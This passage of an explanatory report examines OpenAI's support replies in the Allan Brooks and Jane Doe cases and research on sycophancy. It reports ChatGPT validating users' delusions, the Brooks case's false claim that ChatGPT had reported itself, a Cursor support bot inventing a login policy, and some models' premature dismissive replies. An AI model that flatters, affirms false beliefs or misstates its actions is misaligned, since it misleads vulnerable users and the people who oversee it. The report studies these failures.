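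Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who reviewed hundreds of pages of the transcript, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features" and thought Brooks's cannabis use was significant. Brooks disagreed about the cannabis, which he had smoked for decades without psychological problems. His therapist, whom he started seeing in July, told the Times he did not think Brooks was psychotic or clinically delusional. A reviewer at OpenAI could have confirmed what ChatGPT wrote in May without resolving these disagreements.

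Adler also looked at whether OpenAI could have spotted the problem before Brooks reported it. He used classifiers that OpenAI had developed and released publicly as part of research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. These programs check a chatbot's messages for traits that can reinforce a delusion. Adler ran them on a conversation titled "Chronoarithmic Time Travel", which had more than 200 ChatGPT messages. They flagged 90.9% of the messages for affirming that Brooks was unique, 85.9% for unwavering agreement, 83.2% for over-validation and 81.8% for constant positivity.

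These results cover only one conversation, and Adler noted that the rates varied between conversations. Landymore presents two of the results as if they covered all of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Adler's chart, which the complaint reproduces, has no comparison with ordinary chats, so it doesn't show how unusual a rate of 83% is. The classifiers also don't measure whether a statement is true, so OpenAI could not have used them to find out that chronoarithmics was nonsense.

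Even so, agreement at that rate over more than 200 messages would have been a good reason for a person to look. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had the tools to detect the over-validation but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Milton goes too far in writing that OpenAI had everything it needed to prevent Brooks's spiral. OpenAI had published the classifiers but had not said it was running them on live conversations, and somebody would still have had to decide what to do about a flag. But the results weaken one excuse for the support desk, because staff could have run the same classifiers on the transcript Brooks offered without reading a million words.

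In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. The senders were mostly describing something they found wonderful. Altman forwarded the emails to a few senior colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this "got it on our radar". Two months after those emails, Brooks sent support a clear complaint about the same kind of behavior, and the first substantive reply was about his settings.

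Brooks found other people to read the transcript after he posted a comment on Reddit. The comment led the Times reporters to contact him, and their article caught Adler's attention. Adler later recommended, among other things, that AI companies staff their support teams better.

### OpenAI's response and the lawsuit

An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Freedman that the company was working on how ChatGPT handles situations such as role play, and on improving its models' behavior more generally. After Adler published his analysis, OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that its responses to people in distress had improved since. In 2026 the company told Milton that Brooks's experience was "an incredibly heartbreaking situation". In these statements, OpenAI didn't address the support emails or ChatGPT's claims to have reported itself.

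OpenAI did change ChatGPT. In August 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would get better at detecting distress and would suggest breaks during long sessions. The same week it released GPT-5, which it designed partly to be less sycophantic. OpenAI says it later worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut inappropriate responses to users in distress by 65% to 80%.

That would be a large improvement, though the figures are OpenAI's own. Adler has warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them, according to a Santa Clara University page on chatbot psychosis. A percentage reduction also doesn't show how many people still receive a bad response. In October 2025, according to the complaint, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed signs consistent with mania, psychosis or acute suicidal thinking.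 If one in 100 of them wrote to support, OpenAI would receive 5,600 messages in a week, some from people who still believed what ChatGPT had told them.

Brooks told Milton that he decided to sue when he read the "critical failure" email. He sued OpenAI and Altman in November 2025, and the amended complaint is before the Superior Court in Los Angeles County. It alleges that the defendants designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic" and rushed it to market without enough safety testing. Brooks wants damages, an independent monitor to audit OpenAI, and changes to the product, including warnings about psychological dependency and automatic alerts to a user's emergency contacts about suicidal or delusional thinking.

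The complaint contains some careless errors. A footnote gives the title of Adler's analysis as *Practical Tips for Reducing Chatbot Dependency*, but the title ends in "Chatbot Psychosis". The footnote also dates the analysis to October 27, 2024, about seven months before the events it analyzes. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) covered the analysis on October 2, 2025. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's conduct caused "fatal injury" in California, although Brooks is alive and lives in Ontario. His lawyers presumably copied that wording from another case. These errors don't cast doubt on the support email, since the Times had already quoted the same key phrases.

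Brooks's lawyers now also use OpenAI's reply as evidence against the company. In the complaint, they say that the support worker "admitted" the critical failure, and they place the passage under a heading that says OpenAI acknowledged the manipulation. The reply mentions a failure of safeguards, which is narrower than manipulation. Its value as an admission also depends on what the writer knew. It could be an important statement about OpenAI's systems if the writer had investigated, but if the writer had only read Brooks's email, the lawyers are quoting Brooks's own account as repeated by OpenAI.

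OpenAI had not filed a defense as of March 2026, according to Milton. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law, which represents Brooks, announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. As of late 2026, no source found so far reports a ruling, settlement or trial date in Brooks's own case. If it reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant records, his lawyers could ask for the support desk's drafts and access logs. Those might show whether anyone opened the transcript before replying and whether a model wrote the first draft.

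## What happened when an alleged stalker and the woman he targeted both wrote to OpenAI?

A San Francisco woman who is suing OpenAI under the name Jane Doe alleges that her ex-boyfriend used ChatGPT to stalk and harass her. Her lawsuit quotes OpenAI's courteous replies to both of them. He wrote in August 2025 to get his account back, and said he had suffered "relational abuse". She wrote in November to report him.

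The fullest account is Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), which Doe's lawyers filed on April 9. They describe the man as a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur who became convinced, after months of talking to the model GPT-4o, that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. ChatGPT allegedly told him that he had drawn the attention of "powerful forces". When Doe urged him to see a mental health professional in July 2025, he answered that ChatGPT had scored him "a level 10 in sanity". The complaint says that ChatGPT also wrote dozens of pseudo-clinical reports about Doe, including one that scored his integrity at 96% and hers at 26%, and that he sent the reports to her family, friends and colleagues.

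These are allegations, and Doe does not have the man's chat logs. Her lawyers worked from documents he sent her, his descriptions of his conversations, and emails to OpenAI that he blind-copied to her. The emails are the strongest evidence. Edelson PC's *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a request for an emergency court order, attaches copies of them, and OpenAI's statement to the press did not dispute them. But Doe has only the messages he chose to share, so OpenAI may have sent him others.

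### A ban, a refusal and an apology

On August 28, 2025, OpenAI told the man that it had identified "ongoing activity" in his account that broke its rules on "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that it was deactivating his access immediately. He appealed, and OpenAI acknowledged the appeal and warned that a high volume of requests might delay its answer. It rejected the appeal later the same day, in an email that began "After carefully reviewing your account" and said OpenAI was upholding its decision and would consider no further appeals.

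The next day OpenAI reversed that decision. It wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" his access and apologized for "any inconvenience". The email did not explain the mistake, and it did not mention weapons or the previous day's refusal.

The word "carefully" is poor evidence of a careful review. In *Account Deactivated* (2026), a post on OpenAI's community forum, another customer quotes a refusal from July 2026 that starts with the same words. It says OpenAI is upholding its decision "to issue a warning to your access", although the customer had lost the account. The phrase looks like a template with the penalty swapped in. OpenAI had already told this customer that the deactivation was an error, so the two messages contradicted each other, as they had in the man's case. The repeated wording doesn't show that no human reviewed the appeal, although another forum post, *Cyber Abuse deactivation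 appears to be a classifier false positive*, draws that conclusion after other users quoted the same refusal. A person can read an account closely and then send a template.

According to Edelson PC's complaint, an automated system flagged the man's account, and a human member of the safety team reviewed it the next day and decided that the ban was a mistake. The emails quoted in the complaint refer only to "we" and "our team". The automated flag is likely, since OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes using classifiers, reasoning models and other software to find possible violations. A human reviewer plausibly overturned the day-old refusal, but a second automated check or a correction applied to many accounts at once could also have done so. OpenAI has since reported at least one such bulk correction, to accounts affected by a mass suspension on July 5, 2026, according to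 a reply in the forum thread *Banned for no reason, terrible support*.

Doe's lawyers also say in the complaint that the account under review contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". They found those titles in a screenshot the man sent her around September 25, almost four weeks after OpenAI reinstated him. Later in the complaint, they cite the same titles as evidence that he got worse after the reinstatement. If the conversations were new in September, nobody could have read them during the August review.

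The second title may also be less sinister than it sounds. A law professor who read the exhibits for The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) thought it probably referred to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates fetuses, though he called this guesswork. The man's emails support this reading, since they list files with names like "Fetal Asphyxiation from Maternal Sleep Apnea".

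The weapons flag may therefore have been wrong. Software that looks for chemical weapons might have flagged the man because he wrote constantly about suffocation, airways and aerosols. That is a guess, since the complaint doesn't identify the messages that led to the ban. His arrest in January 2026, partly over alleged bomb threats, doesn't show what was in his account five months earlier, though Edelson PC argues that it proved the ban right. OpenAI may have been right that he wasn't planning a weapon but missed that he was harassing a woman.

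### The login reply

The reinstatement did not restore the man's subscription to ChatGPT Pro, the expensive version. He emailed OpenAI's Trust and Safety team to demand an explanation and "monetary credit". Two days later he wrote again, complaining that OpenAI had accused him of "Mass Casualty Weapons" and blocked him. This time he included a link to one of the reports about Doe, which gave her full name. He called the report "AI scientific research" and wrote that the idea came from "the greatest relational abuse I have ever been subjected to".

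Trust and Safety answered on August 31. It told him to "ensure you are logged into the correct ChatGPT account" and to send a screen recording if that didn't help. It also promised to work with him to solve the problem.

Edelson PC's claim that OpenAI ignored a plainly disturbed man is partly fair, but he had asked for his subscription back, and the reply dealt with that request. His most alarming email came afterwards, in response to the login advice. He begged someone to call him, said it was a matter of "life or death" and said he was writing 215 scientific papers "so fast I don't even have time to read". The complaint quotes no answer to that email and says only that OpenAI later restored his Pro access.

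OpenAI's handling of the link is harder to excuse, because anyone who opened it would have found a report that scored a private person on twelve aspects of her behavior. According to the complaint, OpenAI's rules at the time prohibited using its products to rate people by their social behavior or personal traits. A support worker handling a login problem might never have opened the link, in which case OpenAI had received the evidence but nobody had looked at it.

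### Doe's notice of abuse

On November 13 the man sent OpenAI an email titled "CRIMINAL_DISCOVERY", about what he considered a century of false medical literature on breathing. He blind-copied Doe, who forwarded it that day with a report of her own to the same two addresses, OpenAI's general support and Trust and Safety.

Doe named the man, gave his email address and called him her "ex-boyfriend and stalker". She wrote that for seven months he had used ChatGPT to humiliate her, and that the authoritative-looking documents it produced were reinforcing his delusions. She asked OpenAI to ban him permanently and offered to supply more documents.

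OpenAI could have quickly checked part of Doe's complaint. She wrote that one ChatGPT report had scored her "31.2 out of 120", which is 26%, and the report the man had linked to in August gave her the same final score of 26%. A search of the Trust and Safety mailbox for his address should have turned up that link, along with his "life or death" email and the correspondence about his ban. The forwarded email was also evidence, because it showed that he was sending Doe messages that had nothing to do with her. This evidence would not have proved every allegation of stalking, but it would have confirmed that he was using ChatGPT to produce scored profiles of Doe.

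OpenAI replied the next day from its general support address, in a message signed only "Jomar". The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and said that it "strictly prohibits" the use of its services for harassment or stalking and was "carefully reviewing the information provided". Doe says she heard nothing more. According to Edelson PC, the man's account stayed active and unrestricted until her lawyers intervened in April 2026.

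In the complaint's introduction, Doe's lawyers also say OpenAI promised "appropriate action". They quote only those two words, so it's unclear whether OpenAI promised to act unconditionally or only if its review found a violation. A first name doesn't show whether a person or a language model wrote the reply, and neither does any source found so far.

### What the two of them could learn from the replies

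| | Replies to the man | Reply to Doe |
|---|---|---|
| Main request | The return of his account and Pro subscription | A permanent ban on his account |
| Sympathetic wording | "We sincerely apologize" | "Extremely serious and troubling" |
| Stated finding | OpenAI had deactivated his account by mistake | None |
| Next step | He should check his login and send a recording | OpenAI would review the information she had provided |
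| What followed, according to the complaint | OpenAI restored his Pro access | Doe heard nothing more |

The man learned that OpenAI considered the ban a mistake, but he couldn't tell whether OpenAI had cleared him of everything or only of working on weapons. The offer to "work together" with him didn't mean that anyone had accepted his claim of relational abuse, which the quoted part of the reply didn't mention.

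OpenAI's reply to Doe comes closer to validating her report. "Extremely serious" could describe the allegation, since stalking is serious whether or not a particular report is true, but someone asking for protection could easily think it meant that OpenAI believed her and was about to act. Her lawyers treat the phrase as an admission of sorts and pair it with OpenAI's alleged failure to act.

If the man had written first, accusing Doe of using ChatGPT to harass him, support could have sent him the November reply without changing any of the quoted words. His report would have sounded just as troubling, and the same rule against harassment would have applied. This matters in practice because a stalker can file a false abuse report to get a victim's account banned. OpenAI would be right to check before acting on either person's word, but it would need different replies before and after the check.

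OpenAI had a good reason not to tell Doe much, because the contents of the man's account were private and disclosing them could have harmed him if her accusation had been false. But OpenAI could have told her that the review was over, or that nobody had started it, without revealing anything he had written. She might then have gone to the police or hired a lawyer sooner.

### Did the apology strengthen the man's beliefs?

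Edelson PC argues that when OpenAI told a delusional man that its action against him had been a mistake, it reinforced his belief that he and ChatGPT were right and everyone else was wrong. The argument is plausible because he felt that doctors and other professionals had dismissed him, and a large company then admitted within a day that it had misjudged him.

His emails only partly support the claim that the reinstatement emboldened him. He found the apology inadequate for the "rigor" of his "scientific oversight" and still described himself as a man OpenAI had accused. Doe's lawyers see this as a sign that he had been emboldened, but he was just as sure of himself in July, when he told Doe that he had never met anyone qualified to judge his work. The harassment also began before the apology, around April by the account Doe gave in November. A permanent ban might have fed the same beliefs,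 since he already thought the medical industry was out to get him.

The email that apologized to the man also restored his access to ChatGPT. If his behavior got worse afterwards, the renewed access alone could explain it. The timing doesn't help distinguish between the two explanations. The first explicit threat of physical harm in the complaint is a voicemail from December 31, four months after the reinstatement, in which he told Doe she might not walk away "with your legs intact". Plenty else could have happened in between.

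The chat logs may hold better evidence. The lawyers' argument would have direct support if he pasted the apology into ChatGPT and asked what it proved, if ChatGPT later cited it as a vindication, or if he sent messages using it to persuade Doe's relatives that he was sane. A reader could also compare what he wrote about Doe in the weeks before the ban with what he wrote after it. Even then, it would be hard to know what he would have done if OpenAI had restored the account with a neutral notice, or had written that it had found no weapons activity and had not assessed anything else.

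Doe can win without proving this point. Her lawyers also argue that OpenAI was negligent to restore the man's access to ChatGPT when it had reason to think he was dangerous. That argument depends on what he did with the chatbot and what OpenAI knew.

### OpenAI's answer and the court order

After the January arrest, a criminal court found the man incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. The state took too long to transfer him from jail, and on April 8, 2026, the court ordered his release. That day, Doe's lawyers contacted OpenAI's lawyers and asked the company to close the man's account permanently, tell Doe if he tried to return, warn other possible victims and the police, and hand over his chat logs. According to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*, OpenAI agreed to block the account but rejected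 the other requests.

In the statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said it was reviewing the lawsuit, had "identified and suspended relevant user accounts", and had kept improving how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. It did not explain the August reversal or say what had happened to Doe's report.

OpenAI later gave April 8 as the date it blocked the account and also as the date it first learned about the problem, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with its November reply to Doe. OpenAI may have meant that it first heard of the arrest and release in April. Or Doe's notice may never have been escalated beyond the support desk, so that the people who could suspend the account learned about it only from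 her lawyers. If so, the November reply described a review that nobody with the power to act was carrying out.

On April 13 Judge Harold Kahn issued a temporary restraining order requiring OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a fuller hearing on May 6 and to give the chat logs to Doe's lawyers by April 17. Dupré reports in *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her* that one of those lawyers had said the man had threatened Doe again since his release.

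OpenAI's lawyers objected that barring someone from ChatGPT for every purpose could violate the right to free speech. The Volokh Conspiracy shared some of this concern and noted that the man was not a party to the case and had no chance to speak for himself. OpenAI can ban him on its own, but a court that orders a ban has to respect his constitutional rights. The judge, like the support desk, was working mainly from one person's account of another, though he had far more documents than Doe had sent in November.

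The order did not decide whether OpenAI had mishandled the reports. The material OpenAI must hand over also may not show who reviewed the account. Doe's lawyers had asked for OpenAI's internal messages about the weapons flag, the reinstatement and her notice, but Bloomberg Government's report of the order mentions only the chat logs. The logs would show what a reviewer could have read in August, but not whether anyone read it.

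As of early December 2026, no source found reports the outcome of the May 6 hearing or any later ruling. Doe wants damages and a permanent order that would, among other things, require OpenAI to investigate credible stalking reports promptly and to document its reasons before reversing a safety flag. OpenAI may defend itself as it has in a lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's position that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. Doe could answer that she had reported her stalker to OpenAI by name.

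### Other people who wrote to OpenAI

San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists several ChatGPT lawsuits, including Brooks's, in a coordinated proceeding. No source found so far shows whether Doe's case has joined that proceeding.

Paul Hebert, who runs a group called the AI Recovery Collective, filed a related lawsuit on May 6 without a lawyer. He alleges that ChatGPT worsened a mental health crisis in 2025. According to Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm* (2026), he says he sent OpenAI four written warnings about suicide between June and August that year and got no response. He also asked for a copy of his personal data. OpenAI allegedly acknowledged that request within 43 seconds but did not fulfill it for more than four months.

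An acknowledgement that fast almost certainly came from software. If Hebert's account is accurate, OpenAI sent an automatic reply to a data request but didn't answer four messages about suicide. He may have sent the request and the messages to different addresses. The article quotes none of the correspondence, so it can't show how OpenAI's software or staff interpreted his warnings.

None of the replies quoted in these cases answered someone who claimed a model was conscious. The emails Altman forwarded to colleagues in March 2025 came close to that subject, but no published account found so far includes a reply from OpenAI.

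## Why do replies echo the reporter's account?

OpenAI told Jane Doe that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" a day after she sent it, and told Allan Brooks that his case revealed a "critical failure". As far as the published wording shows, neither reply contained a fact the reporter hadn't supplied. A company can send replies like these without anyone there deciding to believe the reporter. Several ordinary features of support work make such wording more likely, and some have nothing to do with AI.

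### Sympathy chosen by category

People who write template replies know what kind of message each one will answer, such as a harassment report, but not what any one person will say. So the safest opening is one that suits the worst message in the category. "We're so sorry you're going through this" won't offend anyone who is being stalked, and it does little harm if the complaint turns out to be minor.

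A report's category usually comes from the reporter's words. If a woman writes that her ex-partner is using ChatGPT to stalk her, her message belongs under harassment whether or not he is doing it. Her description then determines the reply's opening line before anyone has looked at the evidence.

This is partly inference, because no AI company's templates for behavior reports have turned up publicly. OpenAI seems to reuse wording, since Doe's ex-boyfriend and a forum user received refusals that began with the same words. But both had appealed bans, not reported a model's behavior.

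A template that only expresses sympathy commits the company to very little. It does more damage when it also calls the report serious or promises a careful review, because the company may have written those words months before it received the report.

### How a belief becomes a fact

Support replies often restate the problem so that the customer can correct a misunderstanding. Suppose a man writes, "I believe your chatbot told my brother to stop eating," and the reply begins, "I'm sorry that our chatbot told your brother to stop eating." The reply omits "I believe", and "sorry that" implies that the chatbot did tell him to stop.

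A polite writer has a reason to drop the man's hedge, because "I'm sorry you believe our chatbot told him that" sounds like an accusation of lying. "You wrote that our chatbot told him to stop eating" avoids the accusation without endorsing the claim. The reply to Brooks began this way, with "the situation you've described".

Language models also drop hedges when there is no customer to please. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), a study of how models rewrite text, describes how the model Qwen3 8B turned a radiologist's tentative reading of a scan into a firm conclusion. On medical texts, the models' tendency to overstate the original's certainty grew by another 13 to 20 percentage points by the fifth paraphrase. Instructions in the prompt reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it.

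A behavior report could easily be paraphrased several times, in a summary for the queue, a note to another team and then the reply. OpenAI uses GPT-5 to summarize support tickets for managers, though no source found so far shows that anyone writes replies from those summaries. Complaints also differ from medical notes. Even so, a company could remove all flattery from its AI support agent and still send replies that sound more certain than the reports they answer.

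### Writing without the conversation log

A model that drafts a reply receives the reporter's message, the company's instructions and perhaps some help articles. Unless the company also supplies the conversation log, the model's only description of the event is the reporter's account.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B". They measured the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one as the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. The "push" is the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead. A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead before the suggestion.

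On a question with two possible answers, a model that gives its own answer a 90% probability has a log-odds lead of about 2.2. A push of 1 toward the suggested answer reduces that lead to 1.2, and the model still gives its own answer a 77% probability. If the model starts at 50–50, the same push raises the probability of the suggested answer to 73%.

A support agent that cannot open the log has almost no basis for judging what a chatbot told a reporter's brother, so it doesn't need to be unusually sycophantic to go along with the report. It could also reply that it doesn't know, an option these multiple-choice tests did not offer.

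It is reasonable to give weight to a user's report, since many people who report a chatbot's behavior have seen it happen. *BASIL* (2025), a paper on measuring sycophancy, points out that a user's statement may be valid evidence, so a model that changes its answer may be updating rationally. However, it is a mistake to present the user's evidence as the company's own finding.

In April 2025, a support bot for Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, invented a policy to explain a problem users had reported. Some users had found that switching devices logged them out. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that they asked support and received an email from the bot, signed "Sam", which called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. According to eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Michael Truell, a cofounder,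 apologized on Reddit for the bot's "incorrect response" and said the company was investigating a bug.

Sam told customers who suspected a fault that there wasn't one, so it did not echo them. But like a model drafting a reply to Brooks without his transcript, the bot had to explain an event it had no information about. Even the company was still looking for the cause. Cursor's customers could compare experiences on Reddit and Hacker News, and Truell corrected the error within days, but someone who reports a private conversation has no one to do that with.

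### Does training teach models to agree?

Developers train many chatbots partly on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that this second model scores highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree with users.

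Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In one task, they credited 15 famous poems to the wrong poets and asked for an analysis. The assistants often repeated the wrong name, much like a support reply that accepts a false report, even though they could name the right poet when asked. In another task, the researchers challenged correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

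They also studied 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The effect was modest, though, as no single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about 6%, and people also tended to prefer truthful answers.

An update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished rolling out on April 25, 2025, made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, one of which rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it had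 "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model was slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, users in a small trial liked the update, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the update, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began a full rollback the next day. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Its post doesn't compare versions of the model with and without the thumbs-up data, so it's unclear how much that data contributed to the sycophancy.

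*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) suggests that preference training gets too much of the blame. The paper examines three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Developers first train a base model only to predict text, then fine-tune it on example prompts and answers, and then apply preference training.

One of the tests scored whether a model validated the user, avoided direct guidance or accepted the user's premise. Base models did so in 41% to 53% of the scored responses, models fine-tuned on examples in 75% to 84%, and finished models in 74% to 87%. Across three tests of three models, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

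If this holds for larger models, a company that fine-tuned a support agent on its workers' past replies would also teach it any habit those workers had of affirming what users report.

Yao and colleagues found that base models already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor's claim than to one from an unreliable source. A second behavior, dropping a correct answer when the user objected, was largely absent from base models but appeared in every version with further training. A behavior report can bring out both, because the first email contains a claim and an angry second email is an objection.

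The evidence from preference data is mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets and found that the answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Preference training can make sycophancy worse, as OpenAI believes it did, but fixing only this stage would probably still leave a model that agrees too readily.

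### What a quality check can score

Anyone can tell whether a reply is polite by reading it, but checking whether it is true also requires the conversation log and time to read it.

A company might score replies on politeness, clarity and relevance, with up to five points for each. "I'm sorry that our chatbot told your brother to stop eating" might score 15 out of 15, while "We have not read the conversation yet" might lose points for sounding cold. If managers keep revising the agent's instructions to raise the average score, its replies will drift toward accepting the reporter's account, even though no manager asked for that.

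OpenAI made a similar mistake when it launched the April update. It had measurements of what users liked but none of sycophancy, and it gave those measurements more weight than the testers' doubts.

Having another model grade the replies doesn't solve the problem. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which model graders overrated responses and missed failures that human experts noticed. A grader without the log also has no more evidence than the model that wrote the draft, so it could flag statements about the event that the draft doesn't attribute to the customer, but it couldn't determine which were true.

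### Do newer models still do this?

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 models on about 42,000 factual questions. The researchers asked each question with no opinion from the user, with a correct opinion and with an incorrect one, and worded the opinions in 21 ways. Every model was most accurate when the user's opinion was correct and least accurate when it was wrong. Larger models resisted wrong opinions better.

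Confident opinions swayed the models more than hesitant opinions did, while claims of expertise made little difference. If support agents behave the same way, a reporter who writes "I'm not sure, but" will get a more careful answer than one who expresses no doubt. That would be unfortunate, because people with delusions can be extremely sure of their beliefs.

The most effective wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, accuracy fell from 57% to 28%. Part of this drop may not be sycophancy, since X is a good answer to the question of what "we" think.

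Nicholls and colleagues tested how five models answer a user with delusions. They wrote messages as "Lee", a fictional man who comes to believe that reality is a simulation. Each model received a series of test messages from Lee, with 0, 50 or all 116 turns of the earlier conversation. Human raters scored the risk in each response from 0 to 3. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 1.91, Gemini 3 Pro 1.60 and GPT-4o 1.51, compared with 0.26 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for GPT-5.2 Instant.

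The condition with no previous conversation most resembles a support email. There, Grok still averaged 1.65 and GPT-4o 0.77. When Lee described his reflection as a malevolent entity, GPT-4o suggested a paranormal investigator. The researchers collected only one response for each combination of model, message and history, so small differences mean little. They also found that praise for the user did not consistently accompany riskier responses. Removing compliments from support replies therefore might not stop them from endorsing false claims.

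For *DelusionEval* (2026), Moore, Mock and colleagues replayed 589 excerpts from real conversations with chatbots by 18 people who had reported psychological harm, and had a model grade each new response. Behaviors such as endorsing a delusion appeared in 50.3% of GPT-4o's responses, 64.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 15.6% of GPT-5.4's. The rate in the original transcripts was 86.2%, but the researchers had selected excerpts in which the chatbot behaved badly, so the comparison makes every model look better than it should.

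A model with a low sycophancy score could still respond badly. Qwen3.5-9B had the lowest score of the models tested, at 9.9%, but it discouraged harm in only 5.0% of the relevant cases, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

Models can also go too far in the other direction. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a simulated user who was gradually becoming psychotic. Four models never recognized a clinical problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognized one on day 3 and immediately advised the user to stop talking to it, which the researchers considered premature. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than its predecessor but slightly more likely to give "wet blanket" responses, meaning dismissive or moralizing ones. A support model that erred this way could dismiss an accurate report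 because its author sounds unwell.

These percentages don't carry over directly to support replies. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, some in ChatGPT and some through OpenAI's developer interface. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behavior, such as reinforcing delusions, in the developer interface as in ChatGPT. GPT-5 showed more in ChatGPT, but the difference was smaller. A support agent has its own instructions, help articles and checks, so its rates could differ from those in either setting.

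The general tendency to give weight to a confident claim probably does carry over, because it appeared across so many models and wordings. Good results on delusion tests are less reassuring, because a model can learn in training that mirrors don't contain malevolent entities, but not what is in a log it can't open. GPT-5.2 might respond very well to Lee and still validate a false report that sounds ordinary.

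### One report, four replies

Suppose a father writes to an AI company on Thursday, November 5: "On Tuesday your chatbot told my daughter she could skip her insulin. I think it has been telling her this for weeks." His daughter uses his account, so the company can discuss the conversations with him. The log contains the chatbot's message from Tuesday, but no other messages about insulin from the past month.

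The company could send any of these invented replies:

- **Receipt:** "We received your message on November 5. Your case number is 4417."
- **Sympathetic template:** "We're so sorry to hear about your experience. We take young people's safety very seriously, and our team is carefully reviewing your report."
- **Model-drafted validation:** "I'm so sorry that our chatbot has been telling your daughter to skip her insulin for weeks. This is a serious safety failure. I've escalated it to our safety team."
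- **Reply based on a log check:** "A safety reviewer read this account's conversations from October 5 to November 5. On November 3 the chatbot told your daughter she could skip her insulin. That advice was dangerous. We found no other messages about insulin, and we don't yet know why it gave this answer. If she has missed any doses, please call her doctor now."

| Reply | Factual claim | What could support it |
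|---|---|---|
| Receipt | The message arrived on November 5 | The mail server's record |
| Receipt | The case has the number 4417 | The ticket system |
| Template | The father had a bad experience | His message, for his distress; the log, for its cause |
| Template | The company takes young people's safety seriously | Its rules, staffing and past decisions |
| Template | A team is carefully reviewing the report | A record that a reviewer has opened the case and the log |
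| Validation | The chatbot told the daughter to skip her insulin | The message in the log |
| Validation | It did so for weeks | Several such messages, on dates weeks apart |
| Validation | This is a serious safety failure | The log, medical advice and a check of the safeguards |
| Validation | The safety team has the case | An entry in that team's queue |
| Log check | A reviewer read a month of conversations | The record of who opened the log |
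| Log check | The chatbot gave the advice on November 3 | The message in the log |
| Log check | The advice was dangerous | A clinician or medical guidance |
| Log check | The month contains no other messages about insulin | The reviewer's reading and a search of the log |
| Log check | The company doesn't know the cause | The current state of the investigation |

The validation endorses both the father's true claim about Tuesday and his false claim about the weeks. Its writer had only the email, so could not tell that the second claim was false, and dropped the "I think" with which the father had qualified it. The company could have sent the first three replies unchanged even if the log had contained nothing about insulin.

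Reading a month of conversations takes time, and the father shouldn't have to wait for the most useful advice, which is to call a doctor. That advice is correct whatever the log contains, so any of the other replies could have included it.

### Could support workers with scripts explain it?

Support staff used sympathetic scripts long before they used language models. A worker who can't open the log, has a template for each category and is graded on politeness has good reason to echo the customer's account. The "critical failure" reply to Brooks apparently came from a person. Replies like these can therefore be explained without sycophantic models.

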